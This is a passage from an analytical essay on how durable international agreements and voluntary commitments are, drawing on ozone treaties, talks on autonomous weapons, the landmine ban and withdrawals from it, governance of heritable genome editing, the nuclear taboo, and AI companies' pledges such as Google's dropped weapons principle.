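The parties used the reviews to go much further than the original deal. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. In 2016 they extended the treaty to a group of substitutes that don't harm ozone but warm the climate. Every UN member state has joined, and countries have stopped using about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world,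 and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### Ideas or interests?

In his ozone study for the 1992 special issue, Haas credits atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials, especially at the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UN's environment program. As his account predicts, the United States, where this network was strongest, pushed for cuts before Britain and France, where it was weaker. Karen Litfin, who studied the same negotiations in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), objected that most of the scientists avoided recommending policies. In her account, officials did much of the persuading by choosing how to present the science.

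Although the growth from 24 signatories to every country in the world looks like Finnemore and Sikkink's second stage, China and India refused to join until richer countries had promised money. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the 1990 deal had reserved $80 million for the two of them. They may also have cared about their reputations, but that had not been enough to make them join before 1990.

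The rival explanation is that the cuts were cheap and the most powerful state gained from them. Cass Sunstein argued this in "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007), using the EPA's estimates from the time. The cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $1.4 trillion even if it acted alone, or about $3.6 trillion if other countries acted too, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The figures depend on guesses about the distant future, but the benefits are more than 60 times the costs, so the guesses could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

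The industry's interests had also changed. American producers, led by DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. They expected some regulation at home and did not want to face it alone while European rivals kept selling CFCs. DuPont also thought it could develop substitutes in about five years if rules created a market for them.

Substitutes can't be the whole explanation, because for many uses they weren't ready in 1987. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the treaty led companies to look for them, and that the technology reviews showed governments how much faster they could phase out the chemicals. Some electronics firms that had used a CFC to clean circuit boards found that soap and water worked, and others found that they didn't need to clean the boards at all.

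| Account | What it explains well | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Why governments saw a danger nobody could see directly, and why the US moved early | Why the main producers accepted the cost |
| Norm life cycle | Why staying outside eventually became unusual | Why China and India waited for money |
| Interests and costs | Why the US and DuPont supported limits, and why payments and trade rules worked | How anyone knew that the benefits were so large |

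The expert-influence and economic-interest explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. The EPA could estimate $1.4 trillion in benefits only because it accepted the chemists' theory, so the economic case for the cuts depended partly on the experts. But if the cuts had cost $2 trillion, the same experts would probably have persuaded far fewer governments.

### The CFC-11 emissions

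CFC-11 was once common in insulating foam, and no country was supposed to be producing it for such uses after 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012, and concluded that somebody was probably making it again.

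The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam companies in China, and 18 admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. The Chinese government disputed the scale of the problem but inspected factories, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted some producers. By 2019 annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes, to roughly their level before the rise.

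This is good evidence on two of the tests of durability. Some companies broke the rule when it was profitable, but other parties called this a breach, and the responsible government enforced the ban instead of defending the companies. Detection still took about six years, and scientists never located the source of much of the increase. It also depended on the gas spreading through the atmosphere, where a station in another country could measure it. Inspectors have no similar way to tell from abroad whether a drone's software can choose its own targets.

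### Nuclear energy in 1946

The US government had a detailed expert plan for controlling nuclear energy within a year of using the bomb. A board led by David Lilienthal, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote it for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. The board doubted that inspectors could reliably stop a country from using civilian plants for military purposes, so it proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. A country that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant, which would give other countries perhaps a year's warning.

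Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the UN in June 1946, added a rule that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their bombs first and set up controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

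The experts had agreed, but they advised only one of the two governments that mattered, and each government feared being the one without a bomb. Expert ideas had more effect later. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the shared idea of nuclear arms control. Leaders had no experience of nuclear war, so they relied on the experts' theories about it. When the superpowers signed their first agreements to limit missiles in 1972, both had large arsenals and neither had to accept permanent inferiority.

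### The autonomous weapons conference of November 2026

States are negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Like the Vienna Convention, the CCW is a framework to which states add protocols. Each CCW protocol covers one kind of weapon, and states adopted the most recent one in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

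Most states wanted to go further than they did. On 29 October 2026, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on "an instrument" covering lethal autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had nearly the same support, passing 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions.

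An instrument can be voluntary, so these votes overstate the support for a law. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a better figure, counted during the review conference in November. Even this may be a little high, because according to the legal news service Jurist, the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

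The conference began on 16 November with a draft mandate from the Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, for a group of government experts to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the talks continued informally to get around its veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the changes in wording are clear without Løvold's interpretation.

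| When | What the draft would have the experts do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate", a protocol or some other instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 am | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
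| Saturday, about 3:30 am | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and its delegates reportedly had no permission to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms and had proposed five more years of talks about them. Other countries resisted binding rules more quietly. Two EU diplomats told Politico that these included Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even if Russia had stopped blocking a treaty, others might therefore have objected. Supporters such as Brazil and Ireland gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

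The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Vienna Convention offers some support for this view, since it also contained no limits and the Montreal Protocol followed two and a half years later. But in 1985 the United States was pushing for limits on CFCs, while in 2026 it was resisting a law on autonomous weapons. The new mandate also requires consensus again in 2028, when states must still decide whether the text will be binding.

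### Why unanimity is so hard

If any member can block a text, the text can fail even when nobody is determined to obstruct it. Suppose that each of 128 states accepts a text with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99^128, or about 28%.

| Chance that each state accepts | Chance that all 128 accept | Chance that at least two thirds (86) accept |
|---|---|---|
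| 99.9% | 88% | Almost certain |
| 99% | 28% | Almost certain |
| 95% | 0.1% | Almost certain |
| 75% | Practically zero | 98% |

Each state would have to be about 99.5% likely to accept for there to be a 50% chance of unanimity. A two-thirds majority would be very likely even if each state had a 25% chance of refusing.

States don't decide independently. Allies often take the same position, and a small state may not want to be the only one to object. If the 128 states behaved like 20 blocs, each with a 99% chance of accepting, the chance of unanimity would rise to 82%. Under the CCW's rule, a doubtful state can also stay silent, which is easier than saying yes. But the calculation leaves out opponents like Russia, whose chance of accepting a law was close to zero, and one such state brings the chance of unanimity close to zero whatever the other 127 think.

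Diplomats rarely let a conference end with no text, so they revise the draft until nobody objects. A unanimity rule therefore tends to produce weak agreements rather than none. Opponents of an agreement also have the stronger bargaining position, because they are content if the talks fail.

States keep the consensus rule partly because a vote would not solve their main problem, since a majority can adopt a treaty but can't make the United States or Russia join. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds rule can bind a country that votes no only because that country accepted the procedure when it joined. States might do the same for weapons, for example by agreeing on a weak protocol whose technical limits a large majority could later tighten. The military powers would presumably ask for a veto over those changes.

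### The landmine treaty

Supporters of a stronger rule can also leave the forum and negotiate elsewhere. In May 1996, a conference of the same weapons convention agreed to restrict antipersonnel landmines but not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Countries in the negotiations had to support that aim, and at the final talks in Oslo, two thirds of them could adopt the text. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for mines in Korea. The other countries refused, and the United States stayed out of the treaty. In December, 122 states signed it.

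The norm life cycle fits the landmine ban better than it fits ozone. A coalition of campaign groups, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, had spent years persuading governments. By May 1997, about 60 states, close to a third of the total, supported a ban. Britain and France, which had both produced mines, then backed it, and support doubled within months without a fund or trade penalties. But Finnemore and Sikkink used landmines as an example when they set out the theory, so the fit is not an independent test of it.

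The drawback of leaving the forum was that China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States never joined the treaty. Its members have nonetheless destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost disappeared. Some countries outside the treaty changed their behavior too, though the treaty may not be the only reason, since the United States had already stopped exporting mines in 1992. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, and several of Russia's neighbors have since left the treaty.

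A landmine ban can do some good without the great powers, because a country that stops laying mines protects its own farmers and children whatever Russia does. This is less true of autonomous weapons, because a government that gives them up may mainly worry about facing an enemy that still has them. The closest precedent for banning them without the great powers is probably the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

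Løvold thinks states that want rules on autonomous weapons now have to pursue them outside the CCW. A separate treaty could define the prohibited weapons clearly, make them harder to defend in public, and give companies in member countries a reason not to make parts for them. Its supporters could not simply copy the Montreal Protocol's threshold for entering into force, because a treaty that waits for the main producers to join gives them back their veto. They might copy the protocol's ban on trade with non-members, but the protocol's members made and bought most of the world's CFCs, and a weapons treaty without the United States, Russia or some of the other large arms exporters would have much less trade to withhold.

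## What happens to an agreement when it is broken or threatened

The firms that secretly made CFC-11 broke the Montreal Protocol, but nobody defended them, and their violation probably did not weaken the treaty. Other agreements have lost support even though hardly anyone broke them. Political scientists call a norm's ability to survive such shocks its robustness, and they disagree about what reduces it.

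### Disputes over application and validity

In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argued that whether an open dispute weakens an established norm depends on what the dispute is about. Many scholars had once treated any such dispute as a sign of decay. In disputes over application, people accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case, or what it requires there. These disputes are unavoidable, because nobody can foresee every case, and they often make the norm clearer. When people argue that the norm itself is wrong, they dispute its validity, which takes away the reason for obeying it.

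Their example of a dispute over how an agreement applies is the "responsibility to protect". In 2005 UN members agreed that every state must protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, and that other countries should step in if a state massively fails to do so. In 2008 a cyclone struck Myanmar, whose military rulers rejected foreign help. France's foreign minister wanted to invoke the principle, but other governments refused. The argument established that the principle doesn't cover natural disasters unless the government itself is responsible for massive harm to its people.

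On this account, what people say about a breach matters more than the breach itself. If the United States tortures prisoners but calls the case an exception, or if other states condemn it, the ban on torture may even become stronger. The ban is at risk when people stop describing torture as a violation. But Deitelhoff and Zimmermann accept that constant violations eventually destroy a norm.

Their example of an agreement that decayed is the ban on commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission voted for the ban in 1982, and by the end of the decade no country was whaling commercially. The commission had promised to reconsider the ban once scientists had assessed whale stocks. In the 1990s it accepted a method for calculating safe catches, but never used it to set catch limits. Whaling countries increasingly argued that a ban on hunting plentiful species was illegitimate. They also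 resented how the ban had passed, since environmental groups had encouraged countries that didn't hunt whales to join the commission and vote for it. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission and resumed it in 2019.

*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) compared six cases, including whaling, torture and the slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, and to stay robust when the dispute was about how to apply them and eventually ended. In the four modern cases, challengers turned against the norm itself when they thought the institution in charge of it was unfair, but in the two historical cases, the challengers' power mattered more.

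Six cases is a small sample, and cause and effect may run the other way. For example, a government that has already decided to hunt whales has a good reason to call the ban illegitimate. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reject most claims that norms have died. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, recommend looking at beliefs, rhetoric and actions together. This seems wise, because a government can praise a norm for years while ignoring it.

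### Genome editing: conditions for a first baby

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It became a realistic prospect after 2012, when researchers turned CRISPR, a bacterial defense system, into a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In early 2015 a Chinese team tried CRISPR on human embryos that could not have become babies, with very inaccurate results. Croydon's *Debate Before Decree* reports that *Nature* and *Science* rejected the team's paper before a less prominent journal accepted it.

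That December, the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organizers, chaired the committee that wrote its closing statement. The committee accepted laboratory research but said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". It also said regulators would have to oversee any use. It did not say whose society it meant, how broad the consensus had to be, or who would decide whether it existed.

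In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies took a more permissive position, saying that trials could be acceptable for preventing a serious disease if there was no reasonable alternative, good evidence about the risks, strict oversight and a plan to follow the children and their descendants. The committee wanted continuing public input but did not make consensus a condition, and it wrote that caution did not mean prohibition. Critics complained that "no, unless" had become "yes, if". Nobody could have met the conditions in 2017, but someone who read the report quickly could take it as permission.

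### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, was then recruiting couples in which the man had HIV. His team used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a receptor that HIV uses to enter cells. According to BioEdge, they edited each embryo when it was a single cell. In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, reporters uncovered the project, and He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls. A third child was born in 2019.

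The experiment did not meet the conditions set in 2015 or those set in 2017. Clinics can already remove HIV from sperm before fertilization, so the embryos did not need editing to avoid infection. The edits did not reproduce the natural variant that protects some people, and the twins may have had a mixture of edited and unedited cells. Only a small circle knew about the plan, so the public could not have agreed to it.

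Yet He Jiankui claimed to be following the rules. His application for ethical approval reportedly cited the 2017 report, and he published his own list of ethical principles the week the news broke. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, he was arguing about how the rules applied, and almost everyone rejected his argument. The summit's organizers called the experiment irresponsible, more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned it, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan (about $430,000), and gave two colleagues lighter sentences.

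The court convicted them of practicing medicine illegally. China had official rules against implanting edited embryos, but did not make it a specific crime until a revised criminal law took effect in March 2021. Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* argues that there should also be less extreme ways to stop unethical experiments. One such way is for other scientists to intervene, but this failed in 2018. Several American scientists had known about the plan or the pregnancy, and some had advised against it, but none warned the public. Baltimore called the affair a failure of self-regulation.

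### A moratorium or a pathway

The condemnation was nearly unanimous partly because people could condemn the experiment for different reasons. Those who thought editing a future child was always wrong could join those who thought He Jiankui had done it too early and badly. The organizers of the Hong Kong summit, for example, called the births irresponsible in their closing statement and then proposed to start defining a "translational pathway" towards proper trials.

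| Text | Position on edited babies | What it asked of the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 summit | Irresponsible until the conditions are met | Broad consensus on each proposed use |
| 2017 National Academies report | Trials could be allowed under strict conditions | Continuing input |
| 2018 summit | Too risky now, but time to define a pathway | No consensus required; researchers should attend to effects on society |
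| 2023 summit | "Unacceptable at this time" | Continuing debate about whether anyone should use it |

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on gene-edited babies. Eric Lander was the first author, and the signers included CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, and Paul Berg, an organizer of the Asilomar conference. Under their proposal, no country would allow edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, discussed its plan internationally for about two years, and had broad consensus among its own citizens. Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, did not sign because she preferred strict regulation, and Baltimore thought the word "moratorium" too rigid.

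Both sides opposed edited babies for the time being, but the choice between a moratorium and a pathway mattered because a moratorium puts the burden on whoever wants to end it, while a pathway invites researchers to start working through the steps. There was some evidence that scientists could hold back without a moratorium. Hank Greely had pointed out in 2015, in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, that they had almost all denounced the cloning of human beings without formally agreeing to halt it. A few outsiders claimed to have cloned someone, but there is no good reason to believe them. However, cloning was difficult and few people wanted it, whereas He Jiankui had now shown that a small team could edit an embryo and find willing parents.

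Most governments were already cautious. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed them. Since 2015 the US Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for trials involving such pregnancies, but it has to renew the ban every year. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature.

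The third summit, in London in March 2023, was no more permissive than the second. Its organizers thought that neither the safety standards nor the rules for responsible use were in place. Experiments since 2018 had also shown that cutting an embryo's DNA can destroy large parts of a chromosome.

### Companies, and a law in Japan

In May 2025, three organizations of scientists and companies that develop gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Their members edit cells in existing patients, so they would give up little, and a scandal over a baby harmed by editing could hurt their field. This self-interest makes their call less impressive than one from people who want to edit embryos, but it also gives them a lasting reason to support the moratorium.

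In 2025 a San Francisco startup, Preventive, announced it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether editing embryos could safely prevent disease. It said it would not go ahead unless its research showed the method was safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had looked at countries with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates. A second startup, Manhattan Genomics, had similar aims, and a third, Bootstrap Bio, was also interested in enhancing healthy children.

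Demand may grow too. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*, a feature from July 2026, notes that patients treated for genetic diseases with gene editing can still pass the mutation to their children. Most of them could avoid that by testing IVF embryos and choosing an unaffected one, so the companies still have to show that enough parents have no reasonable alternative.

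Japan responded with a law regulating the handling of genome-edited human embryos. In 2019 a government panel had drafted a report calling for discussions on legislation, but the government did not legislate because nobody was using the technique in clinics, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025). The government returned to the subject after progress in research on reproductive cells, including some made from stem cells. Parliament passed the law on 17 July 2026, according to a ministry summary, *ヒトゲノム編集胚等の取扱いの規制に関する法律（令和８年７月17日成立）の概要* (2026).

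Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare sets out the terms of the country's law on genome-edited embryos in its official notice, *「ヒトゲノム編集胚等の取扱いの規制に関する法律」の公布について* (2026). From 24 July 2027, anyone who puts an edited embryo, egg or sperm into a person faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to ten million yen, or both. Putting one into an animal is also a crime, unless there is no chance that a placenta will begin to form. Researchers can still edit embryos in the laboratory, but they must submit a plan and normally wait 60 days, during which the government can stop or change it. *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* explains that the law also covers embryos made from stem-cell eggs and sperm, which closes a loophole that would have widened as the science improved.

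The law requires the government to review it within five years of taking effect. In an attached resolution, parliament asked officials to set up a way for people to report secret attempts. It also asked them to keep considering clinical use, and to listen to people with inherited diseases and disabilities as well as doctors and ethicists as they do so. A Japanese company that wanted to make edited babies would thus have a procedure for seeking a change in the law, whereas whaling countries felt they had lost any such procedure.

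The case supports Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory about the breach. Other scientists and the Chinese authorities treated the births as a violation, two countries have since written stronger laws, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. The theory is less helpful for understanding what happens afterwards. The 2015 statement prohibited edited babies only until certain conditions were met, so a company that argues about safety is disputing the norm's application, which the theory treats as fairly harmless. If the company wins, edited babies will be born without anyone breaking the norm, and someone who joined the consensus because they oppose all such births would have lost everything they wanted. The consensus may also have changed already, since later texts stopped requiring broad public agreement although no public body had decided to drop that condition.

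### Leaving the landmine treaty

The states that left the landmine treaty withdrew without first breaking it. In March 2025, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they wanted to withdraw. According to Stohl's *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, they wanted every available means of deterring or resisting a Russian attack. Finland soon followed. The three Baltic states completed their withdrawal that December, and Finland and Poland were due to leave early in 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) called this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

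For *Security over Stigma* (2026), Urbonaitė interviewed Lithuanian policymakers, officers and security experts. She concludes that Lithuania was joining a coordinated regional response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, not rejecting humanitarian norms on its own. Acting together probably made leaving easier, since no country had to face criticism alone. Activists build support for a norm in much the same way when they publish many signatures at once.

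The withdrawals still drew criticism. *Anti-personnel mines* (Droege and Brehm, 2025), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, said the challenges to the treaty reflected wider threats to the laws of war. A later article on the ICRC blog disputed the military case for mines, including the claims that they are cheap, protect borders and can be made "smart". Norway, which also borders Russia, signaled that it would stay, according to Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*. But Responsible Statecraft reports unusual divisions among the treaty's traditional champions. Some are also allies of the countries that left, and had reason not to press them too hard.

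The treaty had achieved a good deal by then. Swissinfo reports that the number of people killed or injured by antipersonnel mines each year fell from about 25,000 in 1997 to just over 3,000 in 2013, before rising to 5,700 in 2023 as casualties grew in Ukraine and Myanmar. The departing states did not deny that mines hurt civilians, and they promised to keep to the rest of the laws of war. They argued that the ban had become too risky for countries in their position. It is hard to say whether this argument is about the ban's application or its validity. A clear ban with no exceptions leaves no room to argue over how it applies, so a member that wants an exception has to break the treaty or leave. Precise rules make cheating easier to spot, but they may also lead members to leave over a limited disagreement.

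Ukraine could not legally leave the treaty while it was at war. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point has to wait until the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty. Norwegian People's Aid argues in *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention* that the suspension has no legal merit and that any use of mines would be a clear violation. If Deitelhoff and Zimmermann are right, members that accept the suspension threaten the treaty more than the five that left openly. Once one member can suspend the ban because it is at war, others can expect to do the same, and most countries want mines only when they are at war or expect to be.

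### The nuclear taboo

No treaty that the nuclear powers have joined bans all use of nuclear weapons, but nobody has used one in war since 1945. Nina Tannenwald, in a 1999 article and then in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), attributed this partly to a belief that using them first would be almost unthinkable. American leaders had few such inhibitions in 1945. By 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was complaining about a "tabu" on using the bomb, and he and President Eisenhower wanted to end it. During the Vietnam War, American officials rarely considered nuclear weapons seriously, although North Vietnam had none and the United States was losing. Tannenwald attributes the taboo to the movement against nuclear weapons, pressure from other countries and, over time, leaders' own moral views.

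In 1953 the US government, the most powerful in the world, thought it should be able to treat nuclear weapons like any others, yet the taboo against using them grew stronger afterwards. This is some evidence against the theory that disputes over a norm's validity weaken it. Dulles failed to persuade allies or the public, which suggests that challenging a norm's validity weakens it mainly when others join the challenge.

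Other scholars explain the restraint by fear of retaliation (North Vietnam, for instance, had nuclear-armed allies), a lack of suitable targets, or worry about setting a precedent. Leaders who feel a taboo should continue to hold back even when a nuclear strike would be useful, but leaders who are only weighing costs and benefits could change their minds if a strike were useful enough.

### Testing the taboo on the public

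Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried to separate these explanations with a survey experiment published in 2013. They told about 750 Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria, and that the United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles. Expected civilian deaths were the same for both. Different groups read different estimates of how likely each kind of strike was to succeed.

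In 2017, Sagan and Valentino used a harsher scenario modeled on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. Around 800 Americans read that Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, and that the United States had invaded. The president could push on to Tehran and lose 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing its second-largest city.

| Scenario | Version | Share preferring the nuclear strike |
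|---|---|---|
| Syria (2013) | Both strikes 90% likely to succeed | About 19% |
| Syria | Nuclear 90%, conventional 70% | Just under 40% |
| Syria | Nuclear 90%, conventional 45% | About 51% |
| Iran (2017) | 100,000 Iranian civilians die | About 56% |
| Iran | Two million Iranian civilians die | About 48% |

About 59% said they would approve if the president ordered the strike that killed 100,000 people. In another version, the air force used ordinary bombs to kill the same number, and about 67% preferred this to the ground war. People were therefore somewhat more reluctant to use a nuclear weapon, but many accepted deliberately killing civilians by either method. Each version of the Iran survey had fewer than 200 readers, so the margin of error was at least seven points and the gap between 56% and 48% could be due to chance.

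The Syria results are hard to reconcile with a public taboo against using nuclear weapons. Four in five people avoided the nuclear option when it offered no advantage, but about half chose it when it was twice as likely to work. If people had regarded nuclear weapons as unthinkable, the odds of success should have made little difference.

Later experiments both supported and qualified this. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found in 2022 that many people in Britain, France and Israel would also accept a nuclear strike that offered a military advantage. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in 2021 that support fell when people read more about what a nuclear explosion does to its victims. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reported in 2020 that asking people to think about the laws of war made them less willing to bomb civilians. People who answer a survey in a few minutes may therefore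 approve of a strike they would reject after more thought. But a president's supporters would probably be quick to tell voters about the soldiers' lives the strike had saved, so the original wording may be at least as realistic.

Tannenwald's defenders reply, more basically, that voters do not decide whether to launch, so a taboo could restrain presidents and generals even if the public has none. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied the records of Cold War wargames and found that the American officials and officers who played them were often reluctant to use nuclear weapons. When President Nixon suggested using one in Vietnam in 1972, his adviser Henry Kissinger told him it would be too much. This reply is persuasive about the past, but it means restraint depends on a small number of people. The surveys suggest that if a leader lacked that restraint, the public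 could not be counted on to object, at least at first.

The reaction to Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine is probably better evidence about the nuclear taboo than any survey. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, China and India, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Russia's delegation did not block the text, though two years later Russia widened the circumstances in which its official policy allows nuclear use. The United States had privately warned Russia of severe consequences, so nobody can tell how much of Russia's restraint came from the norm and how much from fear.

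### Penalties, exits and changed incentives

Penalties helped in several of these cases, but only where somebody had power over the offender. In the 1980s the United States got several countries to stop whaling by threatening to ban their seafood or keep their boats out of its waters. In 1988, as Deitelhoff and Zimmermann note, it ended all foreign fishing in those waters, so it could no longer use the second threat. China could imprison He Jiankui because he worked in Shenzhen. Japan's maximum fine is far less than what Preventive has raised, so the ten-year prison term is the real deterrent, but it cannot stop a clinic in a country without such a law. Penalties also do not necessarily change minds. He Jiankui went back to proposing research on embryo editing after his release in 2022.

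Critics of exit clauses tend to overlook their advantages. When a member leaves openly, the others know where it stands, which they may not if it stays and cheats. The landmine treaty also requires a departing member to give a "full explanation" of its reasons, which most treaties on the laws of war do not, according to the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals*. But the five governments that withdrew had an explanation ready, and the treaty did not let other members reject it.

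The rule on armed conflict may even have encouraged them to leave. It was meant to keep the ban in force when members would most want to break it. But a government that expects an invasion must leave at least six months before the war starts, or it stays bound until the war ends. If it thinks there is even a small chance of an attack, it has a reason to leave at once, because it can rejoin later. The drafters could instead have let an invaded member use mines temporarily if it recorded their positions and cleared them afterwards. This might have kept Finland in the treaty, but it would have made the ban conditional. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* emphasizes that the commitment was meant to hold whether or not a member was in danger. Almost every government that lays mines says it is defending itself, so an exception for defense could easily end up allowing most mine use.

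Changed incentives explain the timing of most of these challenges better than changed moral views. Finland and Poland joined the landmine treaty only in 2012, when a Russian attack seemed unlikely, and left after Russia invaded Ukraine. Interest in gene-edited babies grew once the tools improved and investors arrived. Incentives aren't the only factor, though. Norway stayed in the landmine treaty partly because it had less to gain from mines, with only about 200 kilometers of border with Russia compared with more than 1,300 for Finland. But it had also helped create the treaty and would have found it more embarrassing to leave.

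## How long voluntary commitments by AI companies have lasted

Finland kept its promise not to use landmines until its security situation changed. An AI company's situation can change much faster, because a rival may release a better model at any time. Its voluntary commitments are also easier to drop than a treaty, because they are public promises that no law enforces and that the company can usually rewrite on its own.

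| Promise | Most specific part | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI principles, June 2018 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Google, and employees who knew about a project |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Testing by outsiders; tools that identify AI-made content | Anyone, but only where the company published evidence |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025, and don't build a model whose risks are too high | Anyone could look for the framework; mostly only the company could judge the risks |
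| White House accord, September 2026 | Hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee | Auditors hired by the companies |

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI helped analyze drone video. That June the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury".

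The word "principal" left room for a lot of military work, since software that sorts images for an army has other purposes too. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity. But the pledge did cost the company some business. Google let the Maven contract lapse, and in October 2018 it stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the necessary security approvals.

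On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. In the new text, Google promises human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but doesn't rule out any specific application. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change the same day, saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on national security. Human Rights Watch replied that the decision showed why voluntary principles can't replace law.

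Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months. Its argument for ending the pledge resembles that of the states that left the landmine treaty, but those states had to give notice and explain their decision to the other members, while Google had no other members to answer to.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward people who report flaws, help users recognize AI-made content, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

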